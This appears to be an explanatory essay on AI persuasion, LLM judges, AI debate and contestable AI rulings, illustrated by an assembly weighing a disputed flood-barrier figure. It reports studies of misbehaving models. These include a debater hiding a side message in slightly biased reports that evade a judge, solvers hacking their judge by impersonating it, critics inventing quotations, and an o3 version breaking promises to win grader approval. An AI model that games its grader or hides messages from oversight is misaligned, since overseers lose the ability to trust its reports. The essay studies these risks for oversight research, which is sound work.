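The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the bare instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. This makes informing harder to distinguish from persuading, because a briefing also consists of facts and evidence.

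The methods that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and sent that reply. With Meta's Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

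The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer that rewarded a model for writing convincing briefings could get longer and less accurate ones without wanting to deceive anyone.

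Hause Lin and colleagues published similar experiments on voters in *Nature* the same month. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) recount in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The effect in Canada was nearly three times as large, but it fell by more than half when the model could not cite facts and data, Science in Poland reported. Although the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied. Telling chatbots to be factual therefore doesn't guarantee that they will argue equally accurately for both sides.

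A partly overlapping team compared AI with competitive and professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

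Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters for an election campaign that starts early, but it matters less for an assembly, which may vote the day after it reads its briefing.

All these models were instructed to persuade, and most of the questions were about policies or candidates. An assistant instructed to inform may not push consistently in one direction, in which case its influence might favour different sides in different disputes. The experiments show how much a bias could matter if the assistant had one, whether from its instructions, its training or the first report it happened to find.

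### Whether people notice

People in the 2026 experiments were bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

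Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since most of them are false and the truth should have an advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects. The truth had some advantage in producing large shifts, since 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

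Two results from the same experiments are more encouraging. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of conspiracies to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. Corrections also worked in the first experiment. People learned that the AI had misled them, and a second session of the model rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the researchers already knew which conversations were misleading, while an assembly would first have to discover that its briefing was slanted.

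In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with an assistant teaches people when to doubt it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed five of them with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong adviser 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time.

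This finding matters for who should rule, because an assembly seldom learns the true answer to a disputed question before it votes, so rulings are the main feedback its members get about the assistant. Suppose the assistant's figures are disputed 20 times and are wrong in five of those cases. An accurate separate judge would overturn those five, and members would learn to be careful with the assistant's figures. If the assistant ruled instead and upheld itself every time, members would see no errors.

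Organisers could instead warn people beforehand. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation gave some protection. But a warning can also make people doubt good information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people thought it politically biased, so their suspicion helped preserve their misconceptions.

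### A verdict, its reasons, or only the evidence

The studies so far measured how much a persuasive AI can change people's views. An assembly also has to choose what its assistant should provide when someone questions a claim. The assistant could give a verdict with reasons, the evidence alone, or the best argument for each side.

In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims using search results, explanations from an early version of ChatGPT, or both. People who read the model's verdict and explanation were faster than people who read search results, and about as accurate overall. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Giving people the model's arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than people with search results. People who had both the explanation and the search results also did no better than those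 with search results alone.

In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's fact-checks of political headlines. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

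Later work looked at how people use the evidence itself. In the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants read a claim and an AI's verdict, certainty and explanation. They could also open two documents the AI had used, and then decided whether to rely on the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports results from an experiment with the same kind of task. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than the verdict or the explanation. But 83% of those who got no explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one.

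An explanation therefore seems to replace some of the reading it should help with. But people can open a document without judging it well, and someone with a good explanation may need fewer documents. The documents also didn't name their sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. Assembly members might likewise give the "40%" figure more credit than it deserves. To check it, a member needs to know who measured the damage and over which years.

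This suggests giving members the evidence before the assistant's view, though it isn't a reason to ban verdicts from briefings. The order is particularly important if the same assistant may later rule on a factual dispute, because members who have read only its conclusion can't tell whether its ruling adds anything.

### True statements with a side message

An informer can shape a decision by choosing which true statements to present, so fact-checking every sentence would not prevent it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models mathematically how this can happen even when an opponent is watching and the judge reaches the right verdict.

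They describe a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true arguments would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater picks the ones that also suggest neglect. The judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe, but also comes away with a view about who is to blame, which was not part of the debate.

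In the formal model, the debaters argue over the result of a long computation that the judge couldn't carry out alone. At each step, one debater reports the probability that the next digit will be a 1, and the procedure draws the digit using that probability. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then checks only that step. Since everyone estimates these probabilities from samples, the judge has to tolerate small errors.

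Suppose the true probability is always 50% and the judge tolerates errors of up to five points. The debater reports 51% throughout to send one message and 49% to send the other. No single report is far enough off for a challenge to succeed. After 100 steps there will be about 51 or 49 ones, and chance easily hides the difference. After 10,000 steps there will be about 5,100 or 4,900, while chance usually shifts the count by only about 50, so anyone who knows the code can read the message. Under the model's assumption that the final answer isn't very sensitive to such small errors, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes.

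Holland and colleagues proved this about a model and ran no experiment on people or AI systems. Their proof measures how much the record reveals about the hidden question, not whether the judge believes anything false. If the town really had neglected the bridge, the side message would be true and perhaps useful. The proof shows that other influence is possible even when the verdict is correct and the reports are tolerably accurate.

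An assistant informing the assembly would have the same freedom to choose what it presents. It could defend the 40% figure correctly while drawing all its comparisons from towns whose embankments had failed. Its ruling on the barrier would be right, but members would think less of the cheaper embankment without ever having discussed it. A separate judge deciding only whether the 40% figure was correct would have no reason to object.

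The model's remedy is to let the opponent challenge a run of reports that all err in the same direction. Averaging over 100 steps can expose a bias about a tenth the size of the smallest one a single-step check can detect, though it takes the judge more work. An assembly could do something similar by having someone go through the whole briefing, identify the assistant's choices, such as which study came first and which caveats were cut, and count how many favour the barrier.

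### Judges that pick a side

Sometimes the right ruling on a disputed fact is that the evidence conflicts. Two sound studies of the other town might disagree, with one finding a 40% cut in damage and the other almost none. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether LLM judges give that answer when their instructions allow it.

The main test used 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Each judge received all the evidence collected for the claim and could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The instructions described the "conflicting" label in detail, told judges not to treat conflicting evidence as a refutation, and gave three worked examples. Even so, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "supported" or "refuted" on 29.3% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0%. Two open-weight models, Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120b,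 did so on 21.3% and 48.0%. With neutral instructions that only named the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

The judges often recognised the conflict when asked about it. In a fresh session, Xu asked each model whether the same evidence materially supported and also materially refuted the claim, and required quotations for both. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. This check wasn't reliable enough for the other two models. The new question also drew the models' attention to the conflict, so the result doesn't prove that they had recognised it when they ruled.

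Some of these rulings may not be errors. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a caveat about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A sensible person could call that claim refuted. Xu planned an independent human review of the labels but did not complete it, so the rates depend on how the dataset defines a conflict. The judges also picked a side at broadly comparable rates when the right label was "not enough evidence", which suggests that they generally tend not to leave questions open.

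This is a problem for the assembly whichever system rules, because even if the briefing reports both studies, the ruling can discard one. Xu didn't vary the order or wording of the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether an informer could steer the judge towards one side. But a slanted briefing has more chance to sway a judge that tends to pick a side than a judge that is willing to say the evidence conflicts.

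Asking separately whether the evidence conflicts might help. If organisers had blocked a ruling whenever the fresh session of GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides, they would have stopped those 29 unwarranted rulings but also lost six of its 80 correct rulings on one-sided claims. Xu tried a related method with older models, letting a second model look for mixed evidence and veto a ruling. Among the rulings that took a side, the error rate was 20.0% with this method and 20.7% when high confidence was required instead, a difference that could easily be chance.

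Taking a majority vote among several judges can hide the conflict again. In an older panel of three models, nearly half of the unwarranted rulings came from two judges outvoting one that had not picked a side. Ruling a claim "conflicting" whenever at least one judge voted that way cut unwarranted rulings from 18.7% to 10.0%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to unresolved disputes. An assembly loses little by leaving a question open if it can print both disputed figures in its report.

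### What a separate judge adds

An informer that can persuade the members can also persuade a judge who reads its briefing. Splitting the roles does not make the briefing fairer, and none of the experiments suggests that being named judge protects someone from persuasion. Model judges are vulnerable too, as the panel in Zhou's self-grading experiment was.

As with prejudgment, splitting the roles adds almost nothing if the judge sees only the briefing and the member's objection. Oversight researchers use the term *consultancy* for a similar set-up, in which one AI argues for one answer before a separate judge. Splitting the roles also doesn't help in the embankment example, because the slant concerns a question that nobody asked the judge.

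A judge adds more when it runs its own search. It can also explain which claims were misleading, as the second session did in the conspiracy experiments, so that members can revise what they already believe. Just announcing that a figure is wrong might do less, though those experiments didn't test that.

Simpler measures also limit the informer's influence, whoever judges the disputes. Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments weakened misleading advocacy in the conspiracy experiments. Limiting the length and speed of its responses reduced its effect by 4.2 points in the contest with debaters. The assembly could tell its assistant to state the case for the 40% figure in 200 words, and give the objecting member 200 words and some help with research. That would probably help the member more than a new judge who had read only the assistant's side.

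## AI debate: informers who argue before a separate judge

An AI advocate as capable as the assistant would help the objecting member more than 200 words and some research. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models through a contest of this kind, in which a second model attacks what the first one says. The proposal addresses tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly, where training a model on people's judgements of its behaviour fails. Researchers call the general problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor *scalable oversight*.

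A *debate* starts from a question or a proposed action. Two AI models act as informers, taking turns making short statements about it up to a fixed limit, and a person then judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The models learn by *self-play*: copies of a model debate each other many times, and the training algorithm reinforces the behavior that wins. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, as proponents hope, then training models to win would also train them to be honest.

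Fuller wanted two advocates so that a judge could delay forming a theory of the case. In AI debate, the advocates also save the judge most of the checking.

### How one line of argument settles a large question

In a board game with ten possible moves at every turn, it is hard to tell whether the first player can force a win within 20 moves. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of moves, far too many for anyone to go through. A single adviser can't easily prove the answer either, because a winning plan has to cover every reply the other player might make.

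Two debaters can play the game once to settle whether the first player can force a win. The debater who says yes plays first, and the other plays second. The judge only has to confirm that the 20 moves were legal and see who won. If the first player can force a win, the first debater has a winning answer to every reply, and if not, the second debater has a way to stop the win. So as long as both play perfectly, the result shows whether the claim is true, and the judge doesn't have to examine the other possible games.

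Irving and colleagues stated the general result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. Their judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Without a debate, this judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check in full. With two debaters who play optimally, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

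They called this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and models don't play perfectly. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Optimal play in a debate may need more computing power than any real debater has. An honest debater could know that an argument with thousands of steps is wrong somewhere but be unable to find the faulty step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets out rules under which the debater with the correct answer does better on average, even with limited computing time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed another version to deal with arguments whose errors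 are hard to find. One model breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou trained language models to play this version and reported in *When Debate Fails* that its incentives failed, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### A debate about the 40%

Suppose one debater defends the briefing's figure. It says that the other town's five floods before the barrier cost an average of 100 million euros each, and the five since then cost an average of 60 million. It adds that the ten floods are comparable because they all rose above four metres at the town's river gauge.

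The second debater accepts the damage totals and disputes only the last claim. It says two of the later floods peaked at 3.1 and 3.3 metres and cost 15 million each. The five later floods cost 300 million in total, so the other three cost 270 million, or 90 million each. Among comparable floods, the barrier cut damage by 10%.

If the first debater denies those two gauge readings, the judge can look them up, and whoever misreported them loses. If it concedes them, it has to defend 40% some other way. The judge never has to examine how anyone estimated the cost of a flooded basement. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), debate of this kind eventually "zooms in on an easily verifiable claim".

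The judge can accept the damage totals without checking them only because the second debater had an incentive to challenge them and did not. If both debaters learned the totals from the same press release, neither will challenge them and the judge won't check them. Errors shared by the two debaters therefore matter as much as errors shared by an informer and a judge. In many experiments, both debaters are copies of one model.

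Some disputes also can't be narrowed to a gauge reading. The first debater might reply that height is the wrong measure because the two smaller floods lasted longer. The judge would then need some understanding of floods to decide which ones are comparable.

### Consultancy, or one informer and a judge

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears an argument from only one AI and, in many versions, can ask questions. Consultancy is the closest standard test of relying on a single informer, but it doesn't test having one AI both inform and judge, because the consultant never decides the dispute.

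A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends on who picks the consultant's answer. In the usual version, the researchers assign it, and half the time they assign the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this version as a stand-in for training on human feedback. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it reached itself. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 90% of the time. An ordinary assistant is closer to an open consultant, so the usual version exaggerates the danger of listening to one, unless its developer or some bias has led it to favor one side.

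In the first experiments with people, in 2022, short debates did not help participants answer questions about stories they hadn't read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tried again with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and let the debaters show the judge verified quotations. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Many errors in the human consultancies occurred because consultants obscured the relevant evidence.

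By 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters. Much of debate's advantage in these studies may have come from debaters quoting a story the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave model judges the same information as the debaters, debate still beat consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

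The assembly is somewhere between these set-ups. Nobody in the room has read the study behind the 40%, but anyone could.

### People judging a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct what people already believe. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the exchange, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The researchers analysed 507 human judgements.

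Judges' accuracy rose significantly, in the statistical sense, from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (matching 38 and then 53 right answers among 92 people). With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% (matching 41 and then 39 people out of 80), even though the consultant made people more confident.

The debate group happened to start well below 50%, though, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people. The experiment is good evidence that debate helped the people who read it, but weaker evidence that it helped more than a consultant did.

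Other results from the experiment are relevant to how an assembly might use debate. A separate group of judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also pooled the debate judges with those who later discussed the case in groups, and found that confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. Judges in this pool who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole pool.

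The researchers also combined judges' answers by vote, giving confident judges more weight. The accuracy of these combined answers rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When judges instead discussed the case after reading the debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. An assembly that has just heard a debate about a fact might therefore do better to vote at once than to discuss it further, though one experiment with groups of two to four people is weak evidence for such a rule.

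### Models judging a debate

Carro and colleagues had eight language models judge the same debates, for a total of more than 75,000 decisions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It had no significant effect on the other four commercial models, though Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, and debate did no better.

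The stronger models probably knew many of the answers from training, so they had less to gain than people did. But debate also often failed when the researchers instructed the models to start from a false belief. After debate, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false starting belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but they were still mostly wrong.

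In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated what determines whether debate helps. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a program could mark. One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend something it thought false. The researchers compared this procedure with open consultancy, which is the same but without the critic.

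Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, by 14.0 to 15.7 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. A simpler prompt cut one of these gains to 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the critic contributed more than extra computing.

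Debate worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic could do little to improve the judge's decisions.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20b, one of the unsuccessful judges, had done so in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment, people who got an explanation opened fewer of the documents. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two conditions, because they had only five pairings and each met both conditions or neither.

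Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Full debates and debates without rebuttals gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests the assembly could use a short procedure in which one independent critic writes one objection to the 40% figure and the judge checks it against the flood records.

Having a judge at all can help too. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) added a judge to advocate-only debates about contracts. Accuracy improved in all three set-ups where the same model played every part.

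### Debaters who are allowed to agree

Debaters with fixed sides must keep disagreeing even after one sees that the other is right. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed an alternative from human mediation. Two models that gave different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step that explains why they differ. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

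The researchers tested this on expert-level exam questions where the two models had disagreed and one was right. The judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate. This method did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and questions, and it helped the weakest judges most. The two stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

Two comparisons make the result less impressive. Judges who only read both models' independent arguments were right 57.0% of the time. The better model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion, so an assembly that knew which model to trust would have done slightly better by adopting its answers.

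When the two models agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the informers in effect decided those cases, even though a separate judge formally ruled. If both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never corrected it. Their method also assumes that the models are honest. In the flood-barrier case, the collaborative version would probably reach the two gauge readings faster than a debate would. But if the models agreed on 40% because one had persuaded the other, the chair would see a consensus and have little reason to check the gauge.

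### Checking one informer piece by piece

A judge with only one informer can do better than simply believe or disbelieve it, by checking parts of what it claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analysed a process in which a person checks small parts of a claim, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. The idea comes from *interactive proofs*, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

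A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. Random checks can provide this. Suppose an assistant totals the damage from a flood by adding up 400 insurance payments, and gets at least one in 20 of them wrong. A payment picked at random then has at most a 95% chance of matching the records, and the chance that 59 such picks all match is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A person can do this by reading 59 records instead of 400, without knowing how the assistant reached its total.

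But people make mistakes, and each extra check is another chance to reject a correct total. If the person misreads one record in 100, a correct total passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹). Zhang and colleagues modelled this trade-off and found conditions under which several small checks keep both kinds of error low but a single review of the whole argument with the same effort does not. They ran no experiment with people. In simulations where a second model did the checking, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

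This method needs no second AI and no debate, and it would suit any part of the 40% that consists of records. It would not settle what the floods would have cost without a barrier, because no one knows how likely a random check is to expose a bad estimate of something that never happened.

Asking the assistant follow-up questions is not a substitute, because its answers influence what the person asks next and might steer them away from the weak point. Zhang and colleagues keep the guarantee by including in every round a check whose chance of being chosen was fixed before the round began.

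### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

So far the judges have mostly faced debaters that weren't trained against them. When a debater is trained against a judge, the judge's verdict becomes its reward. The debater can then get more reward by solving problems better or by finding arguments that the judge wrongly accepts. Researchers call the second strategy *judge hacking*.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues showed how strongly training can lead a model to seek its grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They further trained some copies on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and other copies on documents implying the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding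 task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The grader was not a debate judge, and the trend varied across tasks. Still, an informer that has learned to work out what its grader wants is poorly suited to arguing before a judge with known weaknesses, and keeping the two separate doesn't remove the informer's incentive to do what the judge rewards.

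Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared training with and without an opponent in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic also argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver didn't. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. The researchers had the answer key but used it only to measure the results.

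With no critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver learned to add text to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. This text appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

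Staying near peak accuracy matters more than the extra two points. People would want a judge only where nobody has an answer key, and there developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop in time.

In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. An instruction to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the critic was rewarded more for attacking. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than they were in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training.

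Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Similar experiments by Wells and colleagues support this, since the solver's answers also improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that those experiments used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training, so the two results don't directly conflict.

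Larger juries are one proposed defence against dishonest debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater can win if the judge makes systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues' own tests give limited support to these ideas. Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. In seven-member panels made up of a single model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Those panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference. The debaters in these tests also had no training in how to exploit a jury.

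### Letting the informer rule

In every debate and consultancy described here, someone other than the debaters or the consultant gives the verdict. Researchers compare two informers with one, or an assisted judge with an unassisted one. They haven't run the comparison the chair needs, in which the same assistant informs people about a disputed fact and then either rules on it or hands it to a separate judge.

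A few results come close, and some of them favour the informer. In the three pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues' judges came within about three points of the critic's own accuracy, so the critic could have given the verdict itself with much the same result. Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to train their critic in two ways. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but made slow progress when its task was to bring the weaker judge round to the right verdict. So when the informer knows more than the judge, having a separate judge can make it harder to reach the truth.

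But in both cases the critic assessed a solution it had not written in that session, whereas the assistant would be ruling on its own figure. The closest evidence is Zhou's self-grading experiment, in which the model came to accept its own wrong answers. That model was small and under training pressure, so the result may be weak evidence about a capable assistant that rules once on a disputed number.

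Dishonest informers are the main reason for having a separate judge, but the experiments have barely tested them. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and found that training soon overrode the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They describe this as a mild test. A model that had learned to mislead, and was rewarded more for doing so, might behave differently.

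The tasks are also narrower than the assembly's. Most have one right answer, and the informers usually argue from what they already know or from a text the researchers supply. Nobody has therefore measured whether opposed models would find the rainfall records that one assistant missed. Carro and colleagues' judges had to pick one of two statements, but a judge assessing the 40% figure might need to say that two sound studies conflict, or that 40% is right for money and 10% for homes. Neither debater in a zero-sum game has a reason to propose such an answer.

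## Contestability: who can overturn an AI's ruling

When a judge has to choose between 40% and 10%, some members of the assembly will be convinced that it chose wrongly. They may be right, and they need a way to appeal. *Contestability* is the ability of the people affected by a ruling to see it, challenge it and have someone else reconsider it.

A contestable procedure isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose one AI judge gets 50 of every 1,000 rulings wrong, and nobody can appeal. Another gets 80 of every 1,000 wrong, but members can appeal to a panel of their peers. They appeal 60 of the 80 wrong rulings, and the panel corrects 50. They also appeal 200 correct rulings, and the panel wrongly overturns 20. That leaves 30 uncorrected errors and 20 new ones, so both procedures end with 50 wrong rulings per 1,000.

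The second procedure requires 260 extra hearings, but people might still reasonably prefer it because members could challenge rulings they thought were wrong. The organisers can also study the 70 overturned rulings to find out which disputes the judge handles badly. They have no comparable record of the first judge's mistakes.

Someone other than the assistant has to review its rulings, a principle the U.S. Supreme Court has also applied to officials. An assistant that rules on its own briefing can consider objections and revise its ruling, but a member who objects can appeal only to that same assistant.

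SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), runs three products that use versions of its language model Grok and settle disputes differently.

| Product | Who writes | Who decides | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia | Grok | Grok | Suggest an edit, which Grok reviews |
| Grok's replies on the social platform X | Grok | Nobody, officially | Argue, or ask again |
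| Community Notes on X | People and AI writers | Volunteer raters | Rate the note, or write another |

### An encyclopedia that reviews its own corrections

Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles and had more than six million by the following August. Readers can't edit the articles, but they can highlight a passage, propose a change and cite sources. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion, and a public log lists the suggestions and their outcomes. Readers can therefore see a ruling and challenge it, but the two roles are combined, since the model that wrote the text also judges the challenge.

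CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok had also come to make more than three-quarters of the suggestions, based on an analysis of the log by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's.

Those rates give no sign that Grok favours its own suggestions, though they can't rule it out, since the two groups may differ in quality. They also show that Grok does not simply defend its articles, because every accepted suggestion changes one. It sometimes rejected its own ideas for sensible reasons. For example, it proposed adding to a politician's article that she had refused to give an interview, then rejected this as a minor conflict that would distract from more important events.

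Other suggestions were wrong. The day after the US government released a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned him, although that batch mentioned him several times. CJR notes that it's unclear how much Musk can influence Grok's decisions. But a reader who objected to the addition would have had to complain to a model that Musk's company controls.

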